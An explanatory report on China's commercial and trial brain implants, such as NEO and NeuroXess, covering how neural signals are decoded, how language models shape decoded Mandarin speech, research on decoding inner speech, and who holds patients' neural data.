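# Privacy and Control of Neural Data from China's AI-Powered Brain Implants

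## The implants, the data they produce and the questions asked in 2026

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or text for a machine. Some BCIs pick up signals through the scalp. Others need surgery, and researchers have tested those in clinical trials for decades, mostly with people who cannot move or speak. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve a surgical BCI for general sale. The device, NEO (short for Neural Electronic Opportunity), lets people with a spinal cord injury in the neck control a robotic glove by imagining hand movements.

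Other Chinese companies have connected brain implants to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to estimate which words are likely to come next and can hold conversations. In January 2025 the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (2025) relayed an announcement by the Shanghai company NeuroXess that one of its patients had held the world's first "mind-to-AI large model" dialogue. By June 2026 news outlets were asking who controls the data from such devices. The answer depends largely on the device. NEO's software infers whether a person is trying to grasp something, while the Chinese implants that produce words are still in trials.

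### Where the electrodes sit

Neurons signal to one another electrically, and a nearby electrode picks up the changes in voltage. Software then "decodes" the signals, as Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* explains, and the result moves a cursor or an artificial limb. The amount of information available to decode depends partly on the electrode's distance from the neurons.

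The skull lies under the scalp, followed by the dura mater (a tough membrane around the brain) and then the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the blurred sum of many neurons' activity. Electrodes on the dura lie under the skull but do not touch the brain. Electrodes below the dura can rest on the brain's surface or enter the tissue, where they can record single neurons firing.

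Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *Reclaiming Hand Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury with Epidural Brain-Computer Interface*, measured part of this difference in NEO's first patient, a man in his fifties. They recorded him through both the scalp and the electrodes on his dura while he imagined grasping. The scalp recordings showed no significant response above 40 Hz (cycles per second), whereas the response at the dura reached past 200 Hz. Software detected his grasps with an F1 score of 0.16 from the scalp and 0.90 from the dura, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed grasps and false alarms. The team also compared his signals with published recordings from the surface of other people's brains, which had finer spatial detail, but that comparison is less controlled because both the people and the equipment differed.

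Placing electrodes closer to neurons carries medical risks. Electrodes under the dura can press on the brain and cause bleeding or swelling, and electrodes inside the brain tissue can shift or become encased in scar-like cells, so the decoder needs frequent recalibration. Liu and colleagues give these as reasons for staying outside the dura. They helped design NEO, and some of them work for its maker, but the trade-off is familiar across the field.

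The usual labels are a poor guide to what an implant might reveal. China's regulator classes NEO as "invasive", its designers call it "minimally invasive", and the developers of another Chinese implant, with electrodes in the same position, call theirs "semi-invasive". On the day of the approval, Reuters explained that an invasive system has electrodes inserted into the brain, but NEO's are not. The position and number of the electrodes, and the part of the brain they cover, are a better guide.

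### NEO, the approved device

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which approves medical devices in China, registered NEO to Neuracle Medical Technology (Shanghai), according to CGTN (2026) and the hospital that led the trial. The Next Web's *China just approved the world's first commercial brain implant* (2026) misattributes the device to NeuraMatrix, and Reuters called the company "Borui Kang", a romanisation of Neuracle's Chinese name. Bo Hong's team at Tsinghua University proposed the underlying design in 2013, according to the university's *Minimally Invasive Brain Computer Interface helps tetraplegia restore hand functions*.

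The approval covers only patients aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck that is more than a year old and has been stable for at least six months. They must be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm, because the glove closes the hand but the patient has to move it to the cup.

In the first patient, surgeons sewed two strips of four electrode contacts onto the dura, over the areas that handle movement and touch in the hand. Each contact is 3.2 mm across. A coin-sized titanium case set into the skull holds the electronics. A coil that the patient attaches magnetically to the scalp powers the implant through the skin, so the implant has no battery. The implant sends the signals wirelessly to a relay unit on the arm, which passes them to a computer that decodes them and drives the glove.

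To decode the signals, the computer filters them into three frequency bands between 15 and 95 Hz, then calculates a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each signal varies and how much each pair of signals rises and falls together. A classifier determines whether the table is more like grasping or rest. It was trained on ten minutes of calibration, in which the patient alternately imagined a grasp and rested. Its measure of similarity ignores overall signal strength, which drifts over the months. Finally, a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how a person passes from one state to the next, smooths the sequence of results so that a single stray result does not open the glove.

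No part of this chain uses a language model. Tsinghua's page mentions only "a machine learning algorithm", and the regulator's list of components includes decoding software but no language model. Neuracle may have changed the software since that first implant in October 2023, but distinguishing grasping from resting doesn't require a language model.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried a report that Neuracle's implant achieved decoding accuracy above 90 percent and a delay of "mere milliseconds" in trials at 11 hospitals. In the first patient, accuracy was 94 percent after calibration, but chance would have given 77 percent. The F1 score is more informative, averaging 0.91 over nine months at home against a chance level of 0.09. The patient's average delay was 1.23 seconds, which includes his reaction time because it was measured from a cue on a screen. The company's figure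 of milliseconds presumably covers only the electronics.

Sources differ slightly on the number of trial patients. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 in the multicentre trial that its Huashan Hospital led, while *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (Gong, 2026) reports 36 patients since 2023. The larger figure probably includes people who received the implant before the multicentre trial began.

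Sales have started slowly. The best recent figures come from Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026), published on 7 December. It dates the approval to 13 March and the first prescription to 13 July, when surgeons at Huashan also carried out the first commercial implantation. By 5 December there had been 14 commercial implantations. The first recipient, who injured his spinal cord in a car accident ten years earlier, can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove. He would like a lighter glove and finer control of his fingers.

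### The systems still in trials

About 120 people in China had by then lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month. Set beside NEO's 14 commercial patients, that figure means that nearly nine in ten of them received their implants in research, so trial paperwork, much more than any customer contract, governs most of the neural data from implants in China today. (Several hundred thousand more people use BCIs that need no surgery.)

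NeuroXess places a flexible sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface. In August 2024 the company and Huashan Hospital implanted a 256-channel version in a 21-year-old woman with epilepsy and used it to decode her movements, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *BCI technology helps users with mobility and language challenges* (2025). A second patient's implant decoded Mandarin speech. Pandaily's *Mandarin Chinese Decoded from Brain Signals* reports that in a NeuroXess speech trial, also in a patient with epilepsy, the system identified 394 common syllables with 71.2 percent accuracy after nine days of training and produced 49.6 characters a minute.

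NeuroXess has since moved to an implant with its own battery inside the body. Yicai Global's *NeuroXess Achieves Milestone With China's First Battery-Integrated Brain Chip Implant* reports that the implant's first user, who cannot move below the shoulders, was controlling devices five days after surgery. NeuroXess's operating system can link the implant to wheelchairs, smart-home equipment and humanoid robots, according to Jiemian's *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*. In June 2026 two men with NeuroXess implants played chess against each other from their beds in different cities, according to The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026). Chess moves can be made without decoding speech, so even one company's implants produce quite different kinds of output.

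A language model can have two separate uses in such a system. It can be part of the decoding, helping to turn uncertain syllables into a likely sentence. It can also be an assistant that the patient talks to. The assistant receives decoded words much as a chatbot receives typed ones, and whoever runs it may end up with a copy. The "dialogue" of January 2025 was with an assistant. The public evidence for it is a company video in which the patient operates a digital avatar to say "Hello" and interacts with an AI model. The video shows that the connection works, but it is not enough to establish that there was a sustained conversation.

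StairMed, also in Shanghai, implants its electrodes deeper. They record single neurons in the cortex, and a second-generation system with 256 channels is intended for speech as well as movement, according to KrASIA's *How far are brain computer interfaces from restoring and extending human ability*. OODA Loop's *China's Brain Implant Startups Take On Musk's Neuralink in New Tech Race* names StairMed as the source of a video in which a paralysed patient plays a computer game through a coin-shaped implant. The video probably shows the trial described in Xinhua's *Chinese research team launches clinical trial for invasive brain-computer interface* (2025), in which a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident learned to play chess and racing games. Xinhua credits a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and Huashan Hospital with that work.

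Beinao-1 comes from the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and the company NeuCyber. Like NEO, it sits outside the dura, but it has 128 channels where NEO has eight, and its developers aim to restore both movement and speech. *China's Beinao-1 brain-computer interface enters registered trials* (Wang, 2026) reports a vocabulary of nearly 100 common Chinese words. This suggests that electrodes outside the dura can pick up speech. The more likely reasons NEO cannot are that it has few contacts, that they lie over the hand area, and that its makers trained the decoder on grasping alone.

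Published counts of Beinao-1 implants conflict. Wang gives nearly 30 by mid-June 2026. Three weeks later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026) repeated a neurosurgeon's lower figure from a newspaper. In October the institute reported more than 44, according to China Economic Net's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026). The institute's numbers deserve more weight because its total operating hours rose from 65,000 in June to 170,000 in October, which requires more than 30 implants running day and night.

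Beinao-1's developers plan to apply for registration in 2027, and until then it remains a research device. The implants from NeuroXess and StairMed are also research devices. *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the country approved a series of BCI devices during the year, so "approved in China" could also refer to devices other than NEO.

### Signals, features, output and decoder

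People who ask about "the data" from an implant may mean any of four things.

Raw signals are the voltages recorded by the implant. NEO samples each of its eight contacts 1,000 times a second, producing nearly 29 million numbers an hour. Features are the quantities that software computes from those signals, which for NEO are the filtered bands and covariance matrices. Raw signals and features together make up neural data. The decoded output is what the software infers from neural data, such as grasp and release commands for NEO, or syllables or a sentence for a speech implant. The decoder is the trained program that maps neural data to output, and its settings retain some information from the recordings used to train it.

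Different parties can hold each of these four under different rules, so a patient can infer little about the other three from a promise about one. A hospital might archive the raw signals while the manufacturer keeps only the decoder. A company might delete all the recordings and keep using the decoder it trained on them.

They also differ in what they reveal. NEO's output would show when and how often a person tried to grasp, but its raw signals contain more information. For example, chewing left muscle noise in the first patient's recordings, and Liu and colleagues had to choose a method that could filter it out. They also used the same eight contacts to record his brain's response when they stimulated nerves in his arm, and the size of that response tracked the recovery of his spinal cord over nine months. The implant therefore served as a medical test as well as a glove controller, although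 the test needed deliberate stimulation and ordinary use would not produce its results.

Raw signals keep their value because someone can always train a new decoder on them. The team at Huashan Hospital has started an alliance to pool recordings from inside the skull and train its own AI model for brain science. The university's account does not link the alliance specifically to NEO's patients. A StairMed representative answered "Exactly" when an interviewer asked whether the company's interest in single-neuron datasets was part of a "data flywheel", a cycle in which more data improves the product, which brings in more users and more data.

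NEO may also send patient information through more than one program. The regulator's notice, as translated in GMT8 Press' *The first invasive brain-computer interface medical device has been approved*, lists "medical testing software" and "clinical management software" alongside the decoding software.

### What the coverage asked

The fullest list of questions is in Fox News' *China approves world's first commercial brain chip*. It asks who owns the brain data, whether anyone may sell it, share it or use it to train AI systems, and whether an insurer, an employer or a government could demand access. It also asks what happens if the company changes its privacy policy once the implant has become part of someone's daily life, and says patients should know who can see the data and how long it will be kept before they agree to anything. The Next Web also asked about ownership, governments compelling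 access, and what will happen when companies start selling implants to healthy people. Chinese media have raised the subject more briefly. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) lists the privacy of neural data among the industry's unresolved problems.

Some of these questions matter more than others for NEO, the device now on sale. The question of who owns "the data" has no single answer while the term covers four different things. Sale and AI training matter most for raw signals and decoders, since a log of grasps has little use outside the patient's own care. Insurers' interest in the data is a near-term concern. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that NEO entered commercial health insurance coverage within four months of approval, and an insurer that pays for an implant has a reason to want proof that the patient uses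 it and benefits. Employers seem a more distant worry, given who is eligible for NEO, though industry observers cited by CGTN expect BCIs to spread into industry and education.

The question about changed privacy policies is hard for any implant, because a patient cannot remove it without surgery. NEO has no power without its external coil, so a patient can stop the recording by taking the coil off, but then loses the use of the glove. NeuroXess's newer implant has its own battery, so its users may have to trust software to stop the recording.

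No public report describes actual harm from NEO's data. The OECD's *China Approves World's First Commercial Brain-Computer Interface Implant*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the approval as a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but none has yet been reported. The entry is AI-generated from news coverage and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it reflects press reports rather than an investigation of the device. NEO has 14 commercial patients, and the first had surgery less than five months ago, so there has also been little time for misuse to happen or come to light.

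The allegation of misuse most relevant to brain implants concerns EEG devices, which need no surgery. Hunterbrook alleged that BrainCo, which makes these devices, had probably harvested brain data from elite athletes and schoolchildren. A BrainCo spokesperson replied that the application deletes users' EEG data after each use. The company's privacy policy lists EEG among the personal data that its devices and applications collect.

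## Finding out what can be decoded from the recorded signals

The last stage of a speech decoder adds information that did not come from the patient. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroXess's speech trial at Huashan Hospital in enough detail to follow every stage. Several of the scientists who led the study work for NeuroXess, according to ALS News Today's *BCI technology may give voice to Mandarin speakers with paralysis*.

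### From voltages to syllables

The trial had one participant, a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy who could still speak. For 13 days she had 256 electrodes on the surface of her brain, mainly so that her doctors could find where her seizures began. The electrodes covered the area that controls the lips, jaw and tongue, and parts of the temporal lobe involved in hearing and language. She read single characters aloud from a screen, which gave the team about nine hours of recordings.

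The implant sampled the signals 15,000 times a second. Software discarded faulty channels, subtracted the average of all channels from each one to remove shared noise, and filtered out the 50 Hz interference from mains electricity. It kept only activity between 70 and 170 Hz, a band that strengthens when the neurons near an electrode are active. It measured that strength every 10 milliseconds, so the decoder received a running record of how active each patch of cortex was.

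The system then had to find where each syllable began. It cut out one second of activity around that moment and passed it to two neural networks. One estimated which of 394 syllables the woman was saying, and the other estimated which of Mandarin's four tones she was using. Each network gave a probability for every option. On recordings not used in training, the trial's syllable accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for guessing. Tone accuracy was 69.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

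Decoders for English usually estimate phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. A Mandarin syllable has at most four phonemes, and getting one wrong can easily produce a different real syllable. Similar phonemes are also hard to tell apart because they often leave inseparable patterns in the recorded signals, as *Decoding Chinese phonemes from intracortical brain signals with hyperbolic-space neural representations* (2023) found using electrodes inside one participant's cortex. Qian and colleagues therefore decoded whole syllables. Yuan, Yang and colleagues, another group working with Huashan, split each syllable into its opening consonant, called the initial, and the rest, called the final, in *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception* (2026).

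Even a perfectly decoded Mandarin syllable does not identify the word. The syllable *jiā*, even with its tone known, can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good", so a language model has to select among them.

### How the language model chooses

For each candidate sentence W, the decoder calculates a score and picks the sentence with the highest one:

**P(signals | W) × P(W)**

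The neural networks supply P(signals | W), the probability of recording these signals if the patient was saying W. The language model uses its training text to estimate P(W), the probability of W before anyone looks at the brain activity. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is proportional to the probability that the patient was saying W, given the signals. Programs usually add the logarithms instead, which produces the same ranking, and the survey *Decoding Linguistic Representations of Human Brain* (2024) describes the calculation as a sum. Scoring every possible sentence would take too long, so the software builds sentences piece by piece and keeps only the most promising. Qian and colleagues' version considered the ten most likely characters.

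Suppose a patient tries to say "I want to sell the house". In Mandarin, "sell" (*mài*) and "buy" (*mǎi*) differ only in tone. Based on the brain signals alone, "sell" scores 0.6 and "buy" scores 0.4. The language model was trained on far more sentences about buying houses than selling them, so it scores "buy" at 0.9 and "sell" at 0.1. Multiplying the two scores for each word gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "sell" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "buy". If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "buy" is 0.36/0.42, or about 86 percent. The screen therefore shows "I want to buy the house", even though "sell" was more likely based on the signals alone.

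If the language model's probabilities match what patients say, the rule makes fewer mistakes over time than relying on the signals alone. But it makes most of its mistakes on unusual sentences, and a patient who refuses a treatment or changes their mind may well be saying something unusual.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments show how much of a sentence can come from the language model. They gave several models the same syllable candidates, decoded from the same brain recordings of patients speaking. An off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters had a character error rate of 105 percent (the rate can exceed 100 because a model may add characters that nobody said). A model ten times larger from the same family had a rate of 55 percent, and the team's own version of the small model, trained for this task, had a rate of 36 percent. Their system also ignores tone, because tones were harder to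 decode than initials and finals. "Buy" and "sell" would therefore reach its language model as the same syllable, *mai*, and the model would have only context to choose between them.

In Qian and colleagues' trial, a simple language model that predicts each character from the two before it raised real-time accuracy from 61.5 to 73.1 percent of characters. According to the paper's methods section, the model's training text consisted of the sentences used in the experiment, and the final test used only five sentences, each read six times. The gain would probably be smaller in open conversation, where the sentences would not be in the training text.

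Decoded text is an estimate of what the patient said, but the language model hides the uncertainty by removing garbled syllables that would have warned a reader. If a hospital or court treats the text as the patient's own words, it may attribute the model's guess to them. Keeping the next most likely sentences and their scores would at least let someone check the result. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that the people who will use these devices should help decide how much language models complete and correct their words.

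### The Mandarin experiments

The woman in Qian and colleagues' trial communicated at roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary Mandarin speech with the language model running. On the day of the test, the system used a microphone to detect when she began each syllable, because the team had run out of time to set up detection from brain signals. They later built a detector that needed no sound and reported that it also worked when speech was silent. It detects only when a syllable starts, and the paper does not report decoding silent sentences.

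She also used her decoded speech to control a robotic arm and talk to a large language model. With the arm, 78.3 percent of characters were correct, but only 54 percent of commands were, because every character in a command had to be right. With the language model, 65.4 percent of characters were correct.

This was probably the "mind-to-AI" dialogue that NeuroXess announced in January 2025. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reported 71 percent accuracy on 142 syllables within five days, from a woman with epilepsy who had the same type of implant. The paper describes five days spent on a first set of 130 syllables, and the same demonstrations. Caixin's *After Brain-Computer Tech Breakthroughs, the Next Challenge Is Bringing It to Market* (2025) said that the patient "was asked to think of words", but the patient in the paper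 read aloud during the tasks. If this was the same patient, she was able to say the words that reached the AI.

INSIDE, another Shanghai start-up working with Huashan, has reported higher accuracy. China Daily's *Breakthrough in Shanghai lab gives voice to thought* (2025) describes ten people with epilepsy communicating "through their thoughts alone". After an average of 100 minutes of training on 54 characters, the system could interpret 1,951 common words and produce a sentence in under half a second. A database of brain recordings that Huashan had built helped it identify phonetic components with more than 83 percent accuracy.

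Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) later described the 83 percent as accuracy on Mandarin's "more than 400 phonemes". Mandarin has a few dozen phonemes and about 400 syllables, so the article evidently confused the two. Neither article explains whether the figure is an average or the best patient's result. Yuan and colleagues' paper is a useful comparison because one of its corresponding authors, Meng Li, appears to be INSIDE's chief scientist. When patients spoke, its decoder identified 59.5 percent of initials and 50.2 percent of finals on average, and 85.1 and 80.2 percent at best. The company's 83 percent is believable as a good patient's result but would be surprising as an average. The patients in the paper spoke aloud or listened, so its results don't support the claim of decoding from "thoughts alone".

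For comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *A brain-to-text framework for decoding natural tonal sentences* (2024) used a small vocabulary, while Feng, Cao and colleagues' *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* covered the full range of characters.

| Study | Participants and electrodes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5, on the brain's surface | 10 sentences using 40 characters, decoded afterwards | 21% of words wrong |
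| Feng and colleagues | Depth electrodes | Sentences from the full character set, decoded afterwards | 71% of characters right in the best participant |
| Qian and colleagues | 1, with 256 electrodes on the surface | 5 sentences in real time | 73.1% of characters right, 49.7 characters a minute |
| China Daily on INSIDE | 10, electrode type not given | 54 characters in training, 1,951 words in use | 83% of phonetic components right, under half a second a sentence |
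| Yuan and colleagues | 12, with 7 to 17 depth electrodes each | 22 or 31 sentences | 14.7% of characters wrong in the best patient, 35.9% on average in the 7 with good enough signals |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. For example, Yuan and colleagues got their best result on sentences made up entirely of syllables from the decoder's training data. When the sentences included new syllables, the lowest error rate for speech was 36 percent.

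American trials have gone further with people whose paralysis prevents them from speaking intelligibly. Sankaran and Chiong cite one patient who produced 78 words a minute from a limited vocabulary, and later systems that were nearly perfectly accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Those results are a better guide than the Mandarin results to what Chinese speech implants may soon be able to do.

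### Speech without an attempt to speak

Most speech implants decode attempted speech, in which the patient tries to say the words, even if no intelligible sound comes out. Inner speech is saying words silently to oneself. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that an implant can pick it up. The study involved four people in the United States with electrodes inside the motor cortex. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and one had had a stroke. One of the four could move only his eyes.

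The researchers first had participants try to say, imagine saying, hear or silently read seven short words. All of these activities produced related patterns in the recorded signals. In one woman, the pattern for imagined words was about half as strong as the pattern for attempted ones. A simple decoder identified her imagined words 72.6 percent of the time and her attempted words 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing.

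Three participants then imagined whole sentences while the system decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14 to 33 percent of words wrong. Two of them also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26 to 54 percent. They had cooperated fully, repeating sentences in their heads on cue for up to an hour to train the decoder. It had also learned from earlier recordings of their attempted speech.

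A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance levels in all three. An implant designed for attempted speech could therefore display a patient's private words on the screen. Stanford Medicine (2025) said inner speech could accidentally "leak out".

Kunz and colleagues tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, using tasks that tend to provoke it. One woman memorised a row of three arrows before moving a joystick in those directions. From electrodes in a speech area, the decoder could distinguish the directions she was remembering. It could not do so when she memorised only one arrow, or a drawing instead. The most likely explanation is that she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". The effect was weaker in a second participant.

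In another task, two participants counted sets of 10 to 20 coloured shapes on a screen. When the researchers used a language model limited to the numbers from one to twenty, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. With the usual large vocabulary, they decoded an average of only 0.45 number words per count for one participant and 2.0 for the other. As the formula implies, someone who already knows what a person is thinking about can extract more from the same signals by restricting P(W) to a few possibilities.

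The researchers asked two participants to think freely about things like a favourite film quote or song lyrics, and the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. It produced more words during these tasks than when the participants tried to clear their minds (22.3 against 5.8 for one participant, 9.3 against 4.6 for the other). But because it still produced words when they were trying to think of nothing, a decoded phrase is poor evidence that someone had that thought. The researchers chose not to publish the phrases, partly for that reason and partly to protect the participants' privacy.

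Later work has mostly built on these findings. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats it as settled that inner speech can be decoded, citing Kunz and colleagues along with recordings from single neurons in another part of the brain. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that an implant in Neuralink's VOICE trial has turned a patient's imagined words into speech, in the voice the patient had before becoming ill. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people as they repeated syllables in their heads, softly or loudly, and found more activity during "louder" inner speech. If implants behave the same way, emphatic private words may be easier to decode than faint ones.

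### How well the safeguards worked

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to stop leaks. The first is for implants that decode attempted speech. The researchers trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labelled every inner sentence as silence. This can work because trying to speak shifts the overall level of neural activity in a consistent direction, called the "motor-intent" dimension, which lets the decoder tell the two apart. In tests on stored recordings, the decoder largely ignored inner speech and was as accurate as before on attempted speech. The researchers have not tested it live, and the inner speech in its training data consisted of sentences that participants imagined on cue.

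The other safeguard, for implants that decode inner speech on purpose, is an unlocking phrase. The system displays nothing until the patient silently says "chitty chitty bang bang", which the researchers chose because it is distinctive and rarely comes up. One participant tested it in 80 trials, half of them with the phrase, and the system responded correctly in 79, or 98.75 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as 93 percent, and even an error rate of one in 80 would mean about a dozen mistakes in every thousand sentences.

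The legal scholar Nita Farahany objected that the safeguards rely on people having more control over their thinking than they do (Michigan Public, 2025). She gave the example of participants being unable to stop the device from decoding the numbers they were counting. That example is weaker than it sounds, because the counting task had no lock and nobody had asked the participants to hide the numbers. Her general point still stands, because the 80 trials used sentences supplied by the researchers and did not test whether the phrase might come to mind unintentionally during a day of ordinary thinking.

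A more serious limit for privacy is that the lock controls only the output. The decoder has to process everything the patient says inwardly to detect the phrase, and the software then suppresses the result. Anyone with the raw recordings could decode them with software that has no lock. Qian and colleagues describe no lock in the NeuroXess system, though they had less need of one because their patient was reading aloud.

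### Whether implants "read thoughts"

What a decoder can pick up depends a great deal on where the electrodes sit. Sankaran and Chiong describe speech as passing through stages in the brain, from meaning, which is spread across much of the cortex, to instructions for the muscles of the mouth and throat. Someone who speaks both English and Chinese has one concept of "woman" but needs different muscle instructions to say it in each language. A decoder that reads muscle instructions mostly picks up what a person is trying to say, while one that reads meaning might also respond when the person watches a film or thinks privately. Sankaran and Chiong accept that Kunz and colleagues' results make this distinction less clear, because inner speech also appears, more faintly, in the motor cortex.

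Motor decoding also depends on the brain still planning speech. In Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist who works on decoding meaning, says the method works only if a person can still turn an idea into a speech plan but can't turn that plan into movement.

Small differences in an implant's position can change what it reveals. In one of Yuan and colleagues' patients, the decoder identified 79 percent of initials when the patient spoke but only 18 percent when the patient listened. In other patients it did well at both, and its lowest error rate for heard sentences was 21.8 percent of characters. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants had electrodes whose signals identified words she heard more accurately than words she tried to say. An implant in the right place could therefore record some of what other people say to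 the patient, even though those people have not consented to it.

The need to train a decoder on each person has long been another barrier. Qian and colleagues' decoder identified syllables with 20.4 percent accuracy after training on five repetitions of each syllable and 55.6 percent after 20. This barrier is getting lower. Most of Yuan and colleagues' patients needed only two or three hours of recording, and Qian and colleagues propose training one model on many people and then adjusting it to each new patient. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports identifying imagined words at better than chance levels in people whose data the decoder had never seen, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. A decoder that beats chance can still be wrong most of the time, but the result shows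 that some of what a decoder learns carries over from one person to another.

The evidence that decoding needs a person's cooperation dates from 2023, when Jerry Tang, Huth and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct the gist of what people heard or imagined. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, their decoder needed long training on each person, worked poorly on anyone else, and failed when people deliberately thought about something different. *Слова без голосу* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2, reports that a version updated since then needs about an hour of training instead of most of a day. Decoding from outside the head has also become more accurate. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, describes a system that used magnetic scans to reconstruct sentences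 as volunteers typed them from memory, with 29 percent of characters wrong.

All these volunteers were willing, and a person who refuses to train a decoder or lie still in a scanner is still well protected. But someone with a speech implant has already spent hours training a decoder, because the device would not work otherwise, and carries the electrodes everywhere. The counting and arrow tasks suggest that once a decoder exists, it can pick up some words that the person did not mean to share. The 2023 findings are therefore much less reassuring for implant patients than for everyone else.

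Spontaneous thought remains hard to decode for the more basic reason that researchers have no record of what the person was saying inwardly and when, which they need to train a decoder. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) makes this point about scans from outside the head, but it applies equally to implants. Researchers therefore train decoders on cued speech. Much of a person's thinking may also not take the form of words.

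The published Mandarin systems decode words that people say aloud or hear, so it is misleading to describe the Chinese implants as "reading thoughts". Implants in the right place can decode inner speech, at least when the patient is trying to communicate. No study reviewed here has turned free private thought into intelligible sentences.

### What movement and speech implants can reveal

NEO's raw signals contain more than grasp and release commands, but probably not words. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants had two sets of electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex, and the researchers could not identify any of the seven words from those electrodes, even when she tried to say them aloud. NEO's contacts cover the same area from farther away. This evidence is indirect and comes from one person and a few words, so it makes speech decoding from NEO unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

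A movement implant can also register an intention before the person acts on it. In the arrow task, the participant had to wait two seconds before she was allowed to move the joystick. During that wait, signals from electrodes in a brain area tuned to hand movement revealed the directions she was going to move it. The evidence for this is good, but it covers only narrow intentions.

An implant that decodes only movement can still reveal private information when the patient uses it to control a phone or computer. NeuroXess's first movement patient operated WeChat and the shopping app Taobao, according to Xinhua. A log of her taps could contain her messages and purchases even though the implant decoded no speech. Yicai Global reports that a later patient controlled devices at 5.2 bits per second, a measure of how much information his choices conveyed. By a formula that BCI researchers commonly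 use, the Mandarin syllable decoder conveyed about 5 bits per syllable, at just under one syllable a second. The two implants conveyed information at similar rates, and how much each reveals about a patient depends on what the patient uses it for.

The evidence that speech implants can decode what patients say is strongest for words they speak or try to speak. It is good for inner speech on cue, though only a few people have taken part, and weak for inner speech that patients did not mean to share. In each case, the decoded text includes the language model's predictions as well as the patient's words.

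Both kinds of implant can reveal something about health. Doctors implanted electrodes in Qian and colleagues' patient to locate the source of her seizures, which they then removed, so the recordings that trained her speech decoder were also part of a diagnosis. The nerve-stimulation test of spinal cord recovery in NEO's first patient is another example. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes implants for Parkinson's disease that already use brain signals to adjust treatment automatically. These examples are solid, but each concerns a condition that doctors were already looking for, so none shows that someone could search a movement or speech recording for an unsuspected illness.

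The evidence on mood is much weaker. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* mentions growing interest in implants that respond to depression, and the possibility of estimating fatigue or frustration during rehabilitation, but gives no accuracy figures for either. The founder of EnterTech, a company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that AI can detect "emotional shifts" through the company's earpiece. This was a sales claim without an accuracy figure, and the earpiece is worn on the skin, not implanted. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Kunz and colleagues tried to infer mood from their recordings. The text decoded by a speech implant is a more obvious source of information about mood, because patients may say how they feel.

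## Tracing who holds the data and what the patient agreed to

An implant's signals pass through several devices on their way to a glove or a screen. Any of those devices can store a copy, which the patient seldom controls.

### From the implant to the hospital

NEO's implant sends its signals through the coil on the scalp, and a Bluetooth link carries them to an external processor. The implant that Huashan Hospital and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are testing instead uses a wearable cap that holds the power supply and the signal receivers, according to Xinhua. The one real control patients have at this stage is taking off the coil or the cap, which stops the signals. They have less control over the receiver's software, because the manufacturer writes it and so decides whether the receiver stores anything.

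The decoding computer is the first place where raw signals, features, decoded output and the decoder can all exist together. Anyone with an administrator's account can copy, change or delete all four. If someone changes the decoder, the same brain activity will produce a different command or word. In a trial, the research team usually has administrator access. A patient at home may be unable to open the files even with the computer in the room.

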